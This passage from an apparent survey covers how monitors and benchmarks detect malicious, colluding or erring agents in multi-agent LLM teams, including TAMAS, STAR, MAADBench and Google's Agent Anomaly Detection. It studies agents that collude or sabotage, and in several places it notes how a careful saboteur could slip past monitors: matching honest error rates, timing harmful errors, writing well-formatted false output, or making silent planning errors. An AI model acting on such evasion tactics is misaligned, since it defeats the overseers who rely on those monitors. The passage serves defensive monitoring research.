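General safety monitors did not work as a substitute. One monitor, which other researchers had trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs. Its accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 79.4% for labelling every run safe. Fernandez Arias and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the agents' reasoning was normal at every step.

### Flagging a run without accusing an agent

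All the agents in these runs were honest and followed their instructions. The attacker controlled only some of the tools and the component that assembled the program. A monitor that flagged every agent whose record contained a fragment could falsely accuse all three specialists in a successful attack. An alarm about the run justifies stopping it and checking where the fragments came from. Signed logs like PeerReview's would help trace them if the tools also signed their outputs.

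An honest agent can also carry part of an attack in other ways, for example when it has been infected. *INFA-Guard* separates infected agents from attackers. A detector with only two labels has to treat an infected agent as either an attacker or harmless, although the agent may be spreading false information unintentionally.

*INFA-Guard* uses the communication graph to help separate attackers from infected agents. Infection spreads through messages, so an infected agent must have a neighbour that is infected or an attacker. If the detector finds an apparently infected agent with no such neighbour, it either clears the agent or checks the neighbours again. This rule makes sense for lies that agents pass to one another, but if the false information came from a poisoned tool, which isn't an agent in the graph, the detector might flag an honest neighbour instead.

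Mohsin and Rahman tested a third kind of carrier, an agent that receives instructions to collude and refuses. They rebuilt AcMAS's detector and ran it on the committee discussions. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents with private instructions to coordinate for an honest purpose, but only 19% of agents with no special instructions. This supports the suspicion that AcMAS partly detects what is in an agent's prompt, whether or not the agent acts on it.

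They also trained a classifier on activations, with refusers among its examples of honest agents. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). The AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model had read, because the classifier had mostly been recognising differences in the prompts.

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations reveal the decision itself by giving agents identical prompts and letting them choose whether to collude. A classifier trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal. With the normal prompts in place, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is far better than reading public positions.

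### Byzantine, colluding and contradicting agents in TAMAS

In other attacks, the agents themselves are malicious. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of attacks on four-agent teams that work in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Three of its six attacks give malicious instructions to one or more agents. It defines a Byzantine agent more narrowly than usual, as a single agent that disrupts the team with bad output, and treats collusion separately.

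The table shows how often each attack succeeded across ten models and three ways of organising a team in the software AutoGen. The models ranged from GPT-4, released in 2023, to Qwen3, released in 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

| Attack | What the agents do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine | One agent gives false, inconsistent or nonsensical output | 20% to 70% |
| Colluding | Two agents coordinate, and both must use a harmful tool | 0% to 34% |
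| Contradicting | Two agents with similar jobs give conflicting information | 4% to 32% |

The paper's text gives a success rate for collusion of 2% to 16%, but its detailed results show a wider range. These results understate the danger, because an attack counted as a success only if both colluders used their tools. When GPT-4o agents took turns in a fixed order, both colluders used their tools in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%.

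The teams rarely refused to continue, so most of the unsuccessful attacks failed for other reasons, such as poor coordination between the attackers. Kavathekar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge many of the outcomes. It agreed least with human labels for contradicting agents, with an F1 of 75%.

TAMAS measures whether attacks succeed, not whether a monitor can identify the attackers. Contradicting agents would be hard to identify by consensus deviation. If two agents with similar jobs disagree and no other agent does that work, there is no majority to compare them with. The monitor would see much the same thing whether both agents were malicious or only one was.

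### Checking each sentence

Attackers that cooperate do more damage than attackers that work separately. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, using teams of five with two attackers. The cooperating attackers read each other's latest replies, then either endorsed the argument or added a new one for the same wrong answer. Across three question sets and three models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo), the team's average success rate was 35.7% against independent attackers and 30.3% against cooperating ones.

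Their defence, STAR, has a language model judge whether each sentence in a reply is true and give its confidence in that judgement. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for its false sentences. If the score is above 0.3, STAR corrects those sentences before other agents read them and excludes the agent from the final vote.

With STAR, the teams answered 70.0% of questions correctly against independent attackers and 69.6% against cooperating ones, so cooperation gave the attackers almost no advantage. This is probably because STAR checks claims against the verifying model's own knowledge, and an accomplice's endorsement doesn't help a false claim pass that check.

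STAR's ability to identify attackers is less certain. Luo and colleagues report a "detection accuracy" above 70% in every test, but this is the share of attackers flagged, and they don't report how often STAR flags honest agents. STAR could flag up to three of the five agents in a round, and flagging three at random would catch 60% of the attackers on average. With only two attackers, at least one of any three flagged agents is honest.

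The scoring rule is likely to flag honest agents that make mistakes. One sentence judged false with a confidence of 0.4 is enough to flag an agent, and a longer reply is more likely to contain such a sentence.

Most of STAR's benefit came from correcting sentences. Against cooperating attackers, correcting sentences without excluding anyone from the vote raised the success rate from 30.3% to 62.7%. Excluding suspects from the vote without correcting any sentences raised it to 42.5%.

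Both measures work only if the attackers write something false. If the four purchasing agents described their $900 payments accurately, STAR would have nothing to correct.

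## Testing 25 detectors on ordinary agent errors: MAADBench

Agents make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, so a monitor has to distinguish malicious actions from ordinary errors. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) covers only ordinary errors and has no planted attackers. Honest agents work together on puzzles, a program marks each action right or wrong, and the benchmark tests how well 25 detectors identify the wrong ones.

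### Rooms with known answers

Ma and colleagues avoid human judgement by building every task from smaller tasks with known answers. The setting is an escape room with one to four puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the agents have to find a clue, work out a number from it, and use that number to adjust an instrument such as a clock or a thermometer.

One example room contains two notes and two thermometers, and one of each is fake. An observer agent has to notice that a program on the fake note has a syntax error. A second agent, the clue solver, works through two short programs on the real note. The first returns 3, and the second uses the 3 to return 16. The benchmark adds 1,000,000, so the thermometer has to rise by 1,000,016 kelvins.

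The observer then has to choose the thermometer that reads 88°C over one that reads −218°C in a comfortable room. A rise of one kelvin equals a rise of one degree Celsius, so a third agent, the item manager, should set the thermometer to 1,000,104°C. Finally, the observer checks whether the puzzle is solved.

The labelling program has the right note, number, unit, thermometer and final reading, so it can mark each action by comparing it with these. If the item manager mistakes the rise for a temperature and subtracts 273, the program marks that action wrong, and nobody needs to read the agent's reasoning.

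The hardest rooms also need a planner, because solving one puzzle can lock the instrument that another puzzle requires. In one such room, only two of the 24 possible orders work. A choice that looks harmless at the start makes the room unsolvable several moves later. The program tries every order in advance, so it can mark a wrong choice as soon as the planner makes it.

These parts can form up to 10³⁷ different rooms, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised the answers. Researchers can also run a new model and get fresh labels at no extra cost.

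### How often honest agents err

Ma and colleagues ran 200 rooms with five models and released 5,200 traces (step-by-step records of the runs). They tested the detectors on the traces with the least randomness, which contain 17,180 labelled actions. About one in five of these actions (19.68%) were wrong.

At an error rate of 20%, an honest agent that takes ten independent actions has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting them all right. About 89% of such agents make at least one mistake, so a monitor that flagged an agent for any error would flag most of the team. The table gives the same calculation for each model, using its error rate across all the traces.

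| Model | Actions wrong | Rooms solved | Chance of an error in ten independent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 48.0% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 29.5% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.8% | 24.4% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 17.1% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.6% | 35.8% | 98% |

One mistake often leads to another, so errors cluster, and somewhat fewer agents make any than if errors were independent. The error rates also depend on how hard Ma and colleagues made the rooms, and newer models would probably make fewer errors. But a lower error rate mostly delays the problem, since mistakes accumulate over many actions just as false alarms do over many rounds.

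Counting errors works better than reacting to the first one. Suppose honest agents get a fifth of their actions wrong and a clumsy saboteur gets half of them wrong. A monitor that flags agents with at least five errors in ten actions catches 62% of these saboteurs and wrongly flags 3.3% of honest agents. If it waits for 40 actions and requires at least 14 errors, it catches 98% and wrongly flags 2%. A careful saboteur could avoid detection by erring only a fifth of the time and choosing the moments when an error does the most harm.

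The monitor would also have to account for each agent's job. The next table shows error rates in the detectors' test set.

| Action | Agent | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next puzzle | Planner | 13.0% |
| Find the real clue | Observer | 3.5% |
| Solve the clue | Clue solver | 24.0% |
| Find and read the instrument | Observer | 8.1% |
| Call a conversion tool | Item manager | 37.5% |
| Work out the new reading | Item manager | 42.7% |
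| Check whether the puzzle is solved | Observer | 0.5% |

An honest item manager gets about 40% of its actions wrong, while an honest observer gets about 4% wrong. A cut-off of 14 errors in 40 actions would flag most honest item managers but miss an observer that made eight times its usual number of errors. A behaviour score therefore needs a separate baseline for each role. If only one agent fills a role, the baseline has to come from other runs.

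### How much labelled data helps

The 25 detectors fall into four groups according to the labels they use. The first group has no labels, the second trains only on actions known to be correct, the third also gets a few labelled errors, and the fourth has labels for all its training data. Ma and colleagues gave most detectors in the third group labels for 5% of the errors, which would be about 135 examples.

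The table shows the best results in each group, together with the two detectors designed for teams of language models, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. The last column averages the AUROC within each kind of action, so it compares wrong clue solutions, for example, only with correct ones.

| Labels | Detector | AUROC, all actions | AUROC, same kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma 4, four sizes | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
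| Correct actions only | DOMINANT | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Correct actions only | BlindGuard | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| A few errors | DeepSAD | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| A few errors | G-Safeguard | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| All | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| All | G-Safeguard | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight language models from Google. In these tests, the models read the trace and judged whether an action was wrong, without being given any examples. Larger versions did no better overall than smaller ones. DOMINANT learns to reconstruct normal graphs and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. DeepSAD learns to place normal actions close together and labelled errors far from them. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the trees before it.

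On MAADBench, the best detector with full labels scored 0.28 higher than the best without labels, compared with a gap of about 0.20 on ADBench, a collection of tabular datasets. A few labels closed most of the MAADBench gap for some methods, but not for language models. The Gemma models reached only 0.57 to 0.63 with three correct and three wrong examples in the prompt.

G-Safeguard did well on MAADBench, but less well than on planted attacks of a type it had trained on. Planted attackers follow instructions that honest agents don't have, whereas an honest error can differ from a correct action by a single digit.

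BlindGuard looks for the agent least like the rest of its team. It did worse than guessing here, which is plausible for a team in which every agent has a different job. The test may also have put it at a disadvantage. BlindGuard's designers described each agent by its reply, but Ma and colleagues' graphs store an agent's standing instructions at its node and its replies on the edges. The instructions are the same whether the agent is right or wrong, so a detector that relied on the nodes would have information about roles but very little about errors.

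### Recognising a hard job instead of a mistake

In the last column of the table, the score for DOMINANT, the best detector trained only on correct actions, falls from 0.70 to 0.45. It can't tell a wrong clue solution from a right one much better than chance, and for some actions it rates correct ones as more suspicious than wrong ones. Its overall score must come largely from rating the kinds of action that most often go wrong as more suspicious.

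A detector can score well without reading any of the agents' work. If five actions (finding the clue, solving it, finding the instrument, working out the reading and checking the puzzle) occurred equally often, a rule that ranked actions only by how often their kind goes wrong would have an AUROC of about 0.82, slightly higher than DeepSAD's overall score.

Such a rule can help decide which steps to double-check, but as a test for bad agents it would flag whichever agent had the hardest job. The average within each kind of action is a better guide to whether a detector detects mistakes, although it gives the final check the same weight as other actions, and errors there are so rare that the results vary widely. XGBoost still ranks first on this average, and the largest Gemma model with six examples scores 0.71, level with the fully trained G-Safeguard.

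XGBoost may have had another advantage. Ma and colleagues split the data at random by action, so the training and test sets could include actions from the same run. XGBoost's input for each action also included the text of everything before it, so it could have learned from a neighbouring action that a particular run had gone wrong. Splitting the data by room would show how well it works on puzzles it wasn't trained on.

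Even with this possible help, XGBoost would make many false accusations. Ma and colleagues used the true number of errors to set each detector's threshold, so XGBoost's F1 of 0.59 is also its precision, which means about four in ten of the actions it flagged were not errors. Its published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of correct actions.

### First errors and their consequences

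When a puzzle contained more than one wrong action, Ma and colleagues measured the share of first, last and in-between errors that the detectors caught. The table shows the results.

| Detector | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 25 | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| XGBoost | 38% | 65% | 67% |
| G-Safeguard, all labels | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| Isolation Forest | 41% | 67% | 5% |

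A first error can be hard to spot because the agent starts from sound information and produces something that looks normal. For example, if the observer picks the fake note, its message still has the usual format and quotes real text. The effects then accumulate, leaving several inconsistencies in the trace. The clue solver may struggle with a program that won't run, and the item manager may receive a number in the wrong unit for the instrument.

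The last error is easier to catch for only some detectors. It is usually a wrong final instrument reading, since the check that follows rarely fails. A wrong reading still looks like ordinary arithmetic, which is probably why Isolation Forest, which had no labels, almost always missed it. XGBoost and G-Safeguard had labels, so they could learn that this step often goes wrong.

The kinds of action involved also account for part of the difference between first and middle errors, so position in the chain matters less than the raw averages suggest. When Ma and colleagues compared each error in a chain with errors on the same actions in general, first errors were at most 4 percentage points harder to catch, and middle errors at most 12 points easier.

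G-Safeguard caught about two-thirds of the later errors but only a sixth of the first ones, so a monitor that relied on it would mostly flag agents that had received bad information. Some of those agents did nothing wrong. For example, if the observer passes on the fake note and the clue solver does its best with it, the benchmark marks the solver's action as an error because its answer doesn't match the known one. By the standard used in distributed computing, the solver isn't faulty, because it followed its assigned behaviour. The traffic lights downstream of a Byzantine light were in a similar position.

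The benchmark sorts errors by cause, labelling a failure as propagation if an earlier action on the same puzzle has already failed. This rule is simple and needs no human judgement, but it can attribute an agent's own mistake to an earlier one. If an item manager receives the wrong number and also gets the conversion wrong, the rule would still label its failure as propagation.

### Errors without visible damage

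Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of errors happened in puzzles that the team still solved. Ma and colleagues call these errors "silent" and those in unsolved puzzles "loud".

Detectors without labelled errors were often worse at detecting loud errors than quieter ones. A plausible wrong number can ruin a puzzle, whereas a reply in the wrong format may be very noticeable but do little harm. Only the detectors trained on labelled errors, excluding the language models, were consistently better at finding loud errors.

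The planner's errors are always silent by this definition, because the team can still solve a badly chosen puzzle and the choice only causes trouble several steps later. These errors were also the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across the 25 detectors. A saboteur acting as planner could presumably exploit this by making choices that look reasonable at the time but leave the team stuck much later.

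### Why results depend on the underlying model

Detectors generally did better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 than on traces from the GPT models. The AUROC of the largest Gemma model with six examples varied the most, by almost 0.38, depending on which model had produced the trace.

The models make different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 failed 54% of the time when it had to find the real clue, while the other four failed less than 3% of the time. Ma and colleagues' breakdown indicates that all of DeepSeek-R1's failures on this action were formatting errors, such as invalid JSON (a standard layout for structured data). But it chose a suitable next puzzle every time, while GPT-5.4 did so only 66% of the time.

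Formatting errors are easy to find because the text looks wrong. GPT-5.4's planning errors appear in well-formed replies, so finding them requires working out what each choice will lead to. A detector can therefore seem good at finding errors in general when it mostly finds bad formatting. Detectors trained on labelled errors varied less, probably because they had examples from all five models.

This matters when an operator replaces the model behind an agent. The new model may make fewer mistakes but in unfamiliar ways, so a threshold set on the old model's traces could miss errors or flag sound work. AcMAS had a similar problem when its agents changed tasks. Operators would need to rerun the tests, and MAADBench is designed for this. Generating all 5,200 traces cost $394, or about eight cents each.

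An attacker has good reason to write valid, well-formatted replies. The errors that detectors find most easily are the least like sabotage, so a detector's average score on honest errors may overstate how well it would detect a careful attacker.

### Naming the agent responsible for a failure

After a team fails, its operator often wants to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. It is easier than monitoring in one respect, because the operator already knows that something went wrong and has the complete record.

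In an early study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) still found it difficult to identify the agent responsible for a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 teams of language-model agents in a dataset called Who&When. Experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step in each failure. According to Ma and colleagues, labelling 184 logs took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

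The best automated method in Zhang and colleagues' tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, weren't accurate enough for practical use. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a starting point and only weak evidence of how well the best current models would do on the same logs.

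An operator who removed the named agent after every failure would have removed the wrong one almost half the time. Counting how often the method names each agent over many failures would be more sensible. Suppose one agent in a team of five causes every failure, the method names it 53.5% of the time, and the wrong accusations fall evenly on the other four. Each innocent agent is then named about 12% of the time, so the guilty one soon stands out. But if the method tends to name the next agent in the chain, as G-Safeguard's results suggest a detector might, the wrong accusations will be concentrated on one honest agent.

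Ma and colleagues describe AgenTracer, a later project from 2026 that tries to get the labels without experts. It uses counterfactual replay, which means changing a step in a failed run and checking whether the outcome changes. It also plants faults in runs so that the source is known from the start. Replay tests responsibility more directly than reading a log does, because correcting a step that merely looks odd won't change the outcome.

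But a replay can succeed by chance, because language-model agents don't always do the same thing twice. If a team solves a task 30% of the time anyway, correcting an irrelevant step will appear to fix the failure in 30% of reruns. Three successes in a row would be much better evidence, since an irrelevant correction would produce them less than 3% of the time. The method also assumes that one step was decisive. If two agents each made an error that was enough to ruin the task, correcting only one of the errors wouldn't fix the failure.

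These methods work on completed runs. Ma and colleagues argue that monitoring requires finding the source while the agents are still working, but leave this to future research. MAADBench could help measure progress because its labels already show which action failed first.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Companies are already selling monitors for deployed agents. In September 2026, Google opened a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for agents on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service examines agents' reasoning traces, tool use and order of actions. It works from logs, so it doesn't slow the agents down.

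The service looks for five kinds of trouble:

- tool misuse, including unsafe combinations of tools and injected instructions
- abuse of identity or privileges, as when an agent acts with authority it shouldn't have
- cascading failures, such as faults that spread between agents or endless loops
- rogue agents that abandon their role, bypass safeguards or depart from their instructions
- resource exhaustion, meaning excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity

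"Rogue agents" is the category closest to Byzantine agents. Injected instructions and cascading failures can involve agents that someone else has misled.

The analysis has three layers. First, fast statistical and machine-learning models scan the traffic and pick out unusual sessions. The second layer examines those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in ordinary language. The third examines individual tool calls closely. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an agent that repeatedly calls a tool to retrieve a company's whole inventory, 100 items at a time. This breaks no explicit rule and causes no errors, but it is unusual enough to be worth checking.

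This arrangement saves money because language-model detectors cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional ones on MAADBench, so Ma and colleagues suggest using them selectively. But the arrangement also has the weakness of an intersection rule, because a session that the first layer doesn't flag never reaches the second. Endless loops and runaway costs should show up clearly in the statistics, but a wrong number in a normal message might not. Conventional detectors without labels did little better than guessing on such errors in MAADBench.

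Google Cloud's overview doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate for the service. Google Cloud says its security software records agent anomalies with a confidence score from 0 to 1, which indicates how likely the session is to contain a true anomaly. Such a score is most useful if it is calibrated, so that about nine in ten sessions scored 0.9 really are anomalous.

*Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's figures for one detector, Token Misuse, which looks for sessions that generate large amounts of unnecessary text. In a test on simulated reviews of legal documents, adding the detector raised the share of deliberate misuse that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work.

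That is a substantial improvement, but "no additional false alarms" is not a false alarm rate, because it leaves out how many legitimate sessions the existing detectors already flagged. The strength of the result also depends on how many sessions Google tested. If Google tried 100 demanding sessions and the new detector flagged none, its true false alarm rate on such work could still be as high as 3%.

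The figures also measure detection of problematic sessions rather than faulty agents. In two of the detector's three patterns, a user asks for excessive text and the agent supplies it. The agent may be following its instructions perfectly, so a correct alarm about the session could wrongly identify the agent as faulty.

Pogorelec reports that Google plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. Customers could then measure the detectors' error rates on their own agents' work, if they know which past sessions were bad.
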